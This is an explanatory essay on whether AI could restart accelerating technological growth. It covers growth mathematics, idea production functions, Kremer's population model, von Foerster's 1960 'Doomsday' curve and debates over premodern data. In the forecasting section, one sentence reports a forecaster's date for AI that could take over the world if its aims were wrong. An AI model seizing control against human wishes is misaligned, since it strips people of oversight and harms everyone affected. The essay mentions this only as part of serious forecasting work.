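# When AI Might Speed Up Technological Progress, and How to Prepare

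## What would it mean for technological progress to speed up?

Technological progress is the growth of knowledge that lets people make more or better things from the same work and materials. For most of history it was slow but accelerating. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, traced the world economy back to 10,000 BCE. Its early doublings probably took millennia, and its latest took nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019. In the richest countries, growth stopped accelerating more than a century ago and has held roughly steady since. Some economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence could start the acceleration again, because AI systems can do part of the work of researchers and a company can get more of them by buying more computer chips. Others expect AI to change a great deal while growth stays near its usual pace for decades.

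Much of this dispute depends on what "faster" means. Technological progress could rise to a higher rate and stay there, like a car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, or it could keep accelerating, like a car whose driver never lifts their foot from the accelerator. Continued acceleration would eventually lead to much more progress.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* notes that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, and that computing capacity that doubles every 18 months (the rule of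 thumb called Moore's law) grows by about 60 per cent a year.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows one example of each. In the hyperbolic example, the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. This example comes from *1960* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog essay by Scott Alexander on the history of growth.

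| Size (start = 1) | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: years for the latest doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 70 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 105 | 250 | 1,750 |
| 16 | 140 | 125 | 1,875 |
| 32 | 175 | 62.5 | 1,937.5 |
| 64 | 210 | about 31 | about 1,969 |
| 1,024 | 350 | about 2 | about 1,998 |
| Infinite | never | 0 | 2,000 |

The doubling times 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and so on add up to 2,000 years, so the last column cannot continue past year 2,000. The size in year *t* is 2,000 ÷ (2,000 − *t*), and the divisor reaches zero in year 2,000. The sum would still be finite if each doubling took only 10 per cent less time than the one before, but it would be larger (10,000 years).

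Growth can accelerate and still be very slow. The hyperbolic quantity takes longer to complete its first five doublings than the exponential one does, and an observer in year 1,800 would have seen little remarkable about its growth.

Nobody seems to expect a real economy, or a real AI system, to reach infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats a formula's prediction of infinity at a finite date as a sign that the formula must stop fitting earlier, when a limit whose effect was once negligible begins to dominate. Exponential formulas also stop fitting eventually, or a population of bacteria would grow to fill the universe. A hyperbola can still best describe growth before the limit takes effect, and that growth may be very large and happen in a short time.

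Ord also points to a kind of growth that lies between the two in the table. Suppose the first doubling took 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 333 and the fourth 250, so that the tenth took 100 years and the hundredth took ten. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so the quantity keeps growing faster but never becomes infinite at any date. The power-law formula that economists usually apply to AI cannot produce growth like this, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a "singularity". So a forecast of accelerating growth need not include a singularity.

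Income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Steady growth of 2 per cent is already exponential, so the phrase "return to exponential growth", sometimes used for an AI-driven acceleration, is imprecise. An acceleration would bring back *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. Alexander's essay describes this kind of growth as coming "back on" if money can buy artificial researchers.

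### Two statistics and what they leave out

Gross world product (GWP), the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These figures are higher than 2 per cent because GWP growth has three parts, which Davidson separates: growth in income per person at the technological frontier, catch-up by poorer countries that adopt what richer ones already use, and population growth. Only the frontier part depends mainly on new technology, so a baby boom or faster catch-up in India would raise GWP growth even without new inventions.

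GWP also leaves out much of what technology brings. The long historical series used in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* doesn't account for the greater variety of goods that people can now buy. When someone uses a chatbot at home to plan a meal or understand a medical letter, the benefit falls largely outside GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own model. Health may be the biggest omission. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-based research will give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this will matter more to them than AI's effect on total output.

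Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to measure technology more directly. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), and statisticians calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of these inputs from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, hours of work by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent. Labour earns about 60 per cent of income, so it gets a weight of 0.6 and capital a weight of 0.4. The combined inputs therefore grow by 1.8 per cent, and the remaining 1.2 per cent is TFP growth.

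Total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated as a remainder, so it includes everything that wasn't counted elsewhere. It rises when management improves, or when factories run their machines for longer hours during a boom. Errors in price statistics also affect it. And an invention adds nothing to TFP until firms use it, which can take decades for a major technology.

Neither statistic tracks the performance of any particular machine. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at roughly 2 per cent throughout. Whether technological progress sped up over that period therefore depends on whether we measure it by transistors or by economic output. The same could well happen with AI, with test scores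 rising much faster than output.

### Where new ideas come from

GWP and TFP describe results. To reason about causes, economists use an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from the research effort and the ideas already found. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it, leaving out a constant, as:

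new ideas per year = L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is research effort, which you can think of as the number of researchers, human or artificial. A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. The two exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas to research effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would find twice as many ideas. Economists usually put it lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, a problem known as "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow of ideas.

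The exponent on A combines two opposite effects. Old ideas help people find new ones, as the microscope did in biology, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of AI engineers who improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, a gain they can make only once. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, doubling the stock of ideas would double the flow of new ones. At β = 1, the stock has no effect on the flow, and above 1, a larger stock reduces it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the measured exponent on A is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which puts β well above zero.

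Dividing the formula by A turns the number of new ideas into a growth rate:

growth rate of technology = L^λ ÷ A^β

What happens next depends on where research effort comes from.

If research effort stays fixed, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. For example, if β = 1 and a group of scientists adds two ideas a year to a stock of 100, their field grows by 2 per cent a year. When the stock reaches 200, they still find two ideas a year, so growth is down to 1 per cent.

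If research effort grows at a constant rate for outside reasons, such as a rising population, technology settles into exponential growth at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ = 1, β = 2 and the research workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If a lucky decade of discoveries pushes growth above this rate, the next ideas become harder to find and growth falls back. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, and it explains how the number of researchers can keep rising without technology growing any faster.

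Technological progress can accelerate when better technology increases research effort. Suppose L rises in proportion to A, because better technology makes it possible to feed more people or run more AI systems. Substituting A for L turns the formula into new ideas per year = A^(1+λ−β). The exponent is now the total elasticity of new ideas to existing ones. Growth slows if the exponent is below 1 (λ < β), stays constant if it equals 1 (λ = β), and speeds up if it is above 1 (λ > β). The next table shows these cases with λ = 1 and initial growth of 2 per cent.

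| Stock of ideas (start = 1) | Growth rate if β = 2 | Growth rate if β = 1 | Growth rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 2% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 0.13% | 2% | 8% |

Steady growth in the middle column needs λ and β to match exactly, so economists call it a knife-edge. Most values of the two exponents lead to fading or to acceleration. (The steady growth that comes from a growing population is sturdier, since it holds for any positive β.)

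The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the table it is 0.5, 1 and 2. As Tadepalli explains, when the ratio is above 1, doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of the technology, which is more than enough to support the next doubling of effort. Below 1, each round yields less than the next one requires. Researchers cannot measure β by itself because a stock of ideas has no natural unit, but they can use growth rates to estimate the ratio. Most attempts to judge whether AI could accelerate its own development depend on that number.

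Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They also warn that elasticities can change along the way, so a process that accelerates this year may run into a scarce input and slow down again, producing only a temporary growth spurt.

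### How large a change counts

Forecasters mean different things by a noticeable speed-up. The mildest common standard is a doubled rate of technological progress, which is one of Ord's markers for "transformative" AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, set the bar for transformative AI at growth in gross world product of 20 to 30 per cent a year, and Davidson defined explosive growth as anything above 30 per cent. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) goes furthest. It describes hunting, farming and industry as three modes of growth, each about a hundred times faster than the one before, and suggests that a fourth might follow.

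| Threshold | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today, per person at the frontier | about 2% | 35 years |
| Today, GWP | about 3% | 23 years |
| Doubled technological progress, if income per person keeps step | about 4% | 18 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% of GWP | 3.8 to 2.6 years |
| Explosive growth | above 30% of GWP | under 2.6 years |
| Hanson's next mode | a hundred times today's pace | about 12 weeks |

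Some effects would fall below every threshold in the table. In the mildest scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth by 2030. World growth is expected to slip by 0.4 points between 2025 and 2026, during a war and an oil shock, so a change of that size could easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, which would be obvious but still not count as explosive.

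Other thresholds are defined by what AI can do, regardless of growth, such as replacing nearly all remote workers or matching the best human experts at almost every mental task. These are vaguer than they look. As Ord notes, a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already amounted to artificial general intelligence, a label many people reserve for future systems. Self-sustaining acceleration does not correspond to any particular level, because it could begin while growth was still slow, and the growth rate could also double once without accelerating further.

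The choice of threshold can move a forecast by many years. If GWP grows by 3 per cent a year now and the growth rate doubles every five years, growth will reach 6 per cent after five years and pass 30 per cent, the threshold for explosive growth, in the seventeenth year. Two forecasters who both expect this path would give dates more than a decade apart if one dated the doubling of the growth rate and the other dated the start of explosive growth.

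Something like this happens with real forecasts. Forethought reports median dates of 2030 from Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, 2045 from Ege Erdil for the full automation of remote work, and 2038 from Ord for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. Because the three are forecasting different things, the gaps between their dates don't measure how much they disagree. Some of the disagreement is still real, because in 2023 Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave dates for AI that could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart.

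A shared measure makes it easier to see what people disagree about. In the fastest of Charles Jones's main scenarios, economic growth rises to 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, puts growth that year at 30 per cent or more. The blogger attributes the gap to automation starting earlier than Jones assumes.

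## Why did growth accelerate for most of history?

The most common explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Better technology let the same land feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which improved technology again. As the population grew, improvements came faster. This ideas feedback loop lasted until families in richer societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose.

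### How the loop worked

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow until food runs short. A valley might have 1,000 people who grow just enough food to raise the next 1,000. If an epidemic kills some of them, the survivors have more land each, more of their children live, and the population recovers. If the population rises above 1,000, hunger and disease bring it back down. If someone invents a better plough and the valley can feed 1,200, people eat better for a few generations, until the population reaches 1,200 and income per person is back where it started. Under these conditions, better technology increases the population but eventually leaves people about as poor as before.

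In the other half of the loop, more people produce more ideas. Any number of families can copy the design of a plough without leaving less of it for others, a property economists call nonrivalry. An invention takes the same work to create whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery, a world of 200 million people gets twice as many discoveries as a world of 100 million, and everyone can use all of them.

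The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the two halves into equations. With the amount of land fixed, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is A ÷ p^(1−α). Population grows until income falls back to subsistence, which makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer uses one third as a generous estimate of 1−α, the share of output that goes to landowners. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

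For ideas, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives:

growth rate of population = g · p ÷ (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

This version assumes that ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0 in the idea production function). Kremer also works out the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology (β = 1). The population growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3), so it still rises as population grows. Because a small improvement in technology adds so many people, the acceleration would stop only if ideas got much harder to find (β of at least 3, with a land share of one third).

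The equation applies to the world as a whole, or to any region without outside contact, so it doesn't imply that more populous countries are richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use ideas from everywhere.

### From the loop to a hyperbola

Suppose that 100 million people increase by 0.1 per cent a year, 200 million by 0.2 per cent and 400 million by 0.4 per cent. The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow the amount of land per person. At 100 million, it shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year. At 200 million, each person has half as much land, but it shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year, so the yearly loss in square metres is the same. Land per person therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date. At that date, the population is infinite:

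population = K ÷ (t₀ − t)

In this formula, t is the current year, t₀ is the final date and K is a constant. In the example, t₀ is 1,000 years away, and each doubling takes half the remaining time.

The growth rate doesn't have to be exactly proportional to population for this to happen. If it rose only with the square root of population, the curve would still reach infinity, but it would take 2,000 years.

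### Doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and join forces against nature, so larger numbers may make life easier. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that seemed to copy another, and found this best fit:

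population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is almost exactly 1, as proportional growth requires, and the estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 per cent. According to the formula, land per person had been shrinking by roughly 700 square metres a year for two thousand years and would reach zero on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. He and his coauthors also ran the formula backwards to find the date of "Adam", when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe. They told pessimists who feared famine that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve because they would be "squeezed to death". The formula had to fail before 2026, because a year before the predicted date the population would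 have to double in six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

TIME reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population, but he and his coauthors were serious about the pattern. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They were also serious about using birth control to hold world population constant, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The measures they listed included heavy taxes on larger families.

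*Science*, which had published the paper, printed several letters responding to it in 1961. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists these letters and the authors' 1962 reply, whose title contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". A projection shows what would happen if a pattern continued, while a forecast is what someone expects to happen.

The formula predicted world population well for three decades, and if anything its figures were too low. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway from the original paper to the predicted doomsday. Population then fell behind the curve. A little over 8 billion people were alive on the predicted date, while the formula gives 179 billion for a year earlier.

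### A million years of population

Kremer's model predicted the curve that von Foerster and colleagues had only loosely explained, and he tested it on population estimates going back to one million BC. The table shows some of these estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average until the next estimate in Kremer's series. The last column divides this rate by the population in billions, so it would stay constant if the growth rate were exactly proportional to population.

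| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
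| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7 |

Across all 37 periods, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with yearly growth about half a percentage point higher. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The table's rows from the year 1000 onwards fit this well, although they omit centuries such as the thirteenth, when the Mongol invasions halted growth. The earlier rows fit badly, and their values in the last column vary about twentyfold. Kremer argues that growth in those periods was tiny on any estimate, so even proportionally large errors are very small in absolute terms.

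He also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and largely ended contact between them. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and therefore more people at the start, should have advanced faster. Those regions were ahead by about 1500, when European ships restored contact.

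| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of the four regions that stayed inhabited falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

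Another possible explanation, besides chance, is that a larger landmass has more kinds of wild plants and animals that people can domesticate. This could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the figure in the table. Still, this evidence does not depend on precise estimates of ancient growth rates, which are the weakest part of the case.

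### From population to world output

A rich society can support more research than a poor one of the same size, so Roodman fitted a curve to gross world product instead of population. This made little difference for most of history, because until 1800 output grew mostly through population growth. His figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

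Roodman added chance by building a model with random shocks, such as plagues, wars and lucky clusters of inventions. These shocks change an economy's size, which affects its later growth, so their effects last. He used the model to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. In some simulations like these, growth took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

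In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, plus or minus 16 years. A later version of this work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), gives the same median. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model implies a 50 per cent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

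Roodman's curve is gentler than Kremer's. Output passes $500 trillion ten years before the curve reaches infinity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by a little under half, less than if the rate were strictly proportional to output and doubled with it, but still enough for output to reach infinity.

Under the model, the probability that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That is too small to be a sensible estimate of what will happen. It depends on the assumption that one equation has governed growth since the end of the ice age and will continue to, and Roodman notes that his calculations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look, though he doesn't expect infinite output.

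### How good are the early figures?

The three good fits draw on related data, which makes them weaker evidence. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces where the main series come from. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his population figures before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas for 10,000 BC to 1900. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) based his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson built on DeLong's estimates. Agreement between these series is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

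Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources and concluded that most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this acceleration continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

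Kremer's own figures show how much depends on a few guesses. World population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year between 4000 and 3000 BC, starting from 7 million people, and by about 0.06 per cent a year between 200 BC and AD 1, starting from 150 million. The growth rate had not increased, even though population had risen twentyfold.

The estimate for AD 1 matters even more. With Kremer's figure of 170 million people, growth speeds up from 0.04 per cent a year in the ten thousand years before AD 1 to 0.06 per cent between AD 1 and 1500. But the estimates reprinted in his appendix run from 133 million to 300 million, the highest of which comes from the demographer John Durand. With Durand's figures for AD 1 and 1500, growth slows from 0.043 to 0.035 per cent a year.

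Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, largely accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 figure would undo the apparent acceleration, and that the real error could easily be larger. But he thought that discarding the bad data mostly returns us to what we believed before seeing it. Growth was far faster over the last 500 years than over the preceding ten thousand, and it sped up within those 500 years, for which the data are better. He considered steady acceleration with random disturbances the simplest explanation of both facts. Garfinkel had also looked at estimates of past population from radiocarbon dating, which are inferred from the number of datable remains. Christiano distrusted these for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, because a change in habits could look like a change in population.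 Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Some of the best-known graphs make the fit look better than it is. Roodman's most striking graph places years by their distance from 2047, with equal gaps between 10, 100 and 1,000 years before that date. On this scale a hyperbola becomes a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from that line. The 69 years from 1950 to 2019 also get more space than the thousand years from 500 to 1500. The amount of space depends on the end year. With an end year of 2100, those 69 years would take up half as much space, and the recent steady growth would be harder to notice. The same growth would look like a dramatic break if the end year were 2020, because the period would take up more than three times as much space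 as it does in Roodman's graph.

This problem affects the graph more than Roodman's estimate, because he got 2047 by fitting his model to the data and tested the model statistically. Hanson counted back from 2050 in one graph and called that date somewhat arbitrary, but he also plotted growth rates against the size of the economy, which needs no end year. AI Impacts did much the same with doubling times, and growth still rises roughly in line with size. These plots remove the distortion, but they use the same data, which still involve guesswork.

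### Did population really keep up with technology?

Historians also question the loop's assumption that population stays close to what technology can support. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, Bret Devereaux (2025) argues that premodern societies often had room to grow for centuries at a time. Farmers were still spreading onto new land when industrialization began. Populations grew slowly, so a plague, an invasion or a better technique usually came before they reached the limit. The worst plagues seem to have resulted more from trade routes and crowded cities than from hunger.

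Devereaux, a historian of Rome, also objects to the idea that all premodern societies were equally poor. Two peasants may both eat 3,000 calories a day, but one has a house with a tiled roof, plenty of pottery and water from an aqueduct, while the other lives in a mud hut with none of these. A model that counts only food treats them as equally poor. He does find Malthusian effects in history, most clearly around the Black Death. Wages were under pressure before the plague and often rose afterwards.

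Much of this is compatible with Kremer's argument, which requires population to follow technology only over very long periods. Devereaux himself says that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. A more serious problem is that population growth may be a poor measure of how quickly people came up with new ideas. If population grew because farmers were clearing forests with methods their ancestors already knew, the growth required no new inventions. Garfinkel reached a similar view from reading about the history of agriculture, and thinks Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in premodern growth.

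### One curve or several jumps

Hanson thinks growth rose in steps. In a May 2000 version of his paper, he fitted three exponential modes to world output since two million BC. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. The change to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while the change to industry was gradual because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. His curve had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola.

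More adjustable numbers make a closer fit easier to get, and Hanson's model has eight, while a hyperbola has two or three. The model's predictions have also been poor. It had the world economy moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11 per cent a year, but world output took nineteen years to double after 2000. The hyperbola that Hanson used for comparison did no better, since it reached infinity in 2004. The early data don't favour his model either. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that they are pretty poor for the forager and early farming eras.

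The sharpest disagreement is over whether the Industrial Revolution began a new mode of growth, as Hanson thinks, or continued an acceleration already under way, as Christiano thinks. Christiano thinks people consider three separate modes mainly because farming and industry are popularly seen as sudden revolutions, a view he thinks rests on the same kind of guesswork as the doubtful population figures. He finds a jump plausible for farming, because farming could suddenly start to matter once people grew more food than they found. For industry, he thinks historians have so many competing explanations that none is compelling.

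The timing gives Christiano some support. In Kremer's figures, world population was already growing by 0.25 per cent a year in the sixteenth century and by 0.45 per cent in the late eighteenth, before steam power had spread far. But this doesn't rule out Garfinkel's alternative, since a single transition spread over several centuries would also produce rising growth rates from 1500 onwards.

Statistical tests suggest a real burst of growth in the nineteenth century. Roodman fitted his model to the data up to a given date, then checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three results that high in a row are unlikely if the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend. Kremer's test for a break in 1800 was less clear. He found no break in the full series,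 but did find one when he left out the data after 1960. Most likely, growth was already speeding up by 1500 and then rose faster than the earlier trend implied. The data from before 1500 are too poor to tell whether growth followed a curve or a few jumps.

Rejecting the smooth curve leaves open whether growth could jump again. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition gives us less reason to expect another explosion. Hanson expects one anyway. He suggests that a new mode of growth may become possible only when the world economy is large enough, or that a larger economy offers more chances to discover one. In either case, continued growth could eventually set off another jump, even after a long period at a steady rate.

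## Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?

The usual answer is that smaller families broke the ideas feedback loop. Alexander's essay *1960*, which grew out of a conversation with Christiano, makes this argument in several steps. Alexander calls parts of it very speculative, but most of the steps match the historical record fairly well.

### From people to tractors

The first step in the explanation is a biological limit. Even with unlimited food, population can grow only as fast as people can have and raise children. If every couple raises four children, population doubles each generation, which is about 2.8 per cent a year with generations of 25 years. That would turn two people into 18 quintillion in roughly 1,500 years, but the percentage rate would stay the same. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising percentage rate, so population eventually had to stop growing hyperbolically.

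Once output grows faster than population can, income per person rises. Christiano theorizes that England reached this point around 1650. Before then, incomes fell whenever the population recovered from a plague. Afterwards, population and income per person rose together.

Couples then began to have fewer children than they could afford. Alexander mentions the cost of college and the difficulty of maternity leave. This choice seems to have held back population growth before the biological limit did. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), while six surviving children per couple would have produced growth of more than 4 per cent.

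Industrial societies could still use their extra output to build machines. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, and a factory can make tractors much faster than families can raise farmhands. But growing populations had supplied inventions as well as labour, and machines replaced only the labour. Alexander concludes that societies lost their reliable way of turning money into researchers, apart from sending more people to college, and that AI might provide a new one.

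The conclusion is a little too strong, because spending on research kept rising. Machines freed people from farm work, and some of their children became scientists. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that US investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1 per cent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 per cent in recent years. But a share of GDP cannot keep rising forever, so increasing it could replace population growth only for a time.

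### Which year did it stop?

Alexander dates the end of the acceleration to about 1960, while Davidson dates something different, the break in the loop, to about 1880.

| Date | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between about 1850 and 1900 | Britain | Total output left its hyperbolic path (Alexander) |
| About 1880 | Leading economies | More output stopped leading to more people (Davidson) |
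| About 1900 | Leading economies | Growth in income per person stopped rising (Davidson) |
| About 1960 | World | Growth in total output stopped rising (Alexander) |
| 1963 | World | Population growth peaked (IBTimes UK) |

World output kept accelerating for decades after growth in the leading economies had become steady, because it also depends on population growth and on poorer countries catching up. In much of the world, better medicine and sanitation lowered death rates well before birth rates fell. Japan and other countries were also adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

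The earlier dates matter more for new technology because most inventions came from a few rich countries. Jones points out that China and India were still too poor in 1970 to contribute much to frontier research. This helps explain why the fastest population growth in history did not bring the fastest technological progress.

These dates are approximate. US income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year since around 1870, so the American figures show no clear break in 1880 or 1900. Davidson notes that growth in England and Western Europe was less even.

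World population growth peaked in 1963, only three years after von Foerster published his equation. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Population still stayed above the equation's predictions until the 1990s, because the equation implied growth of only about 1.6 per cent a year in 1963, well below the actual rate.

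Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, four months before von Foerster's doomsday date, and growth for the year at 0.83 per cent. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. Von Foerster's equation implied more than 25 billion by 2020.

### Fewer children and more schooling

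Economists have a more specific explanation for smaller families, based on education. Where farming methods never change, children learn most of what they need by working beside their parents. When methods change quickly, schooling becomes more valuable. Because schooling is also expensive, parents have fewer children and educate each of them for longer. In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil published an influential model of this trade-off, in which technological progress raises the value of education and eventually lowers the birth rate. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) lists their work among many papers that use education to explain the demographic transition and the start of modern growth.

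This is compatible with most of Alexander's argument, but it makes the loss of population growth look less damaging. A smaller generation with more schooling may produce as many researchers as a larger, less educated one.

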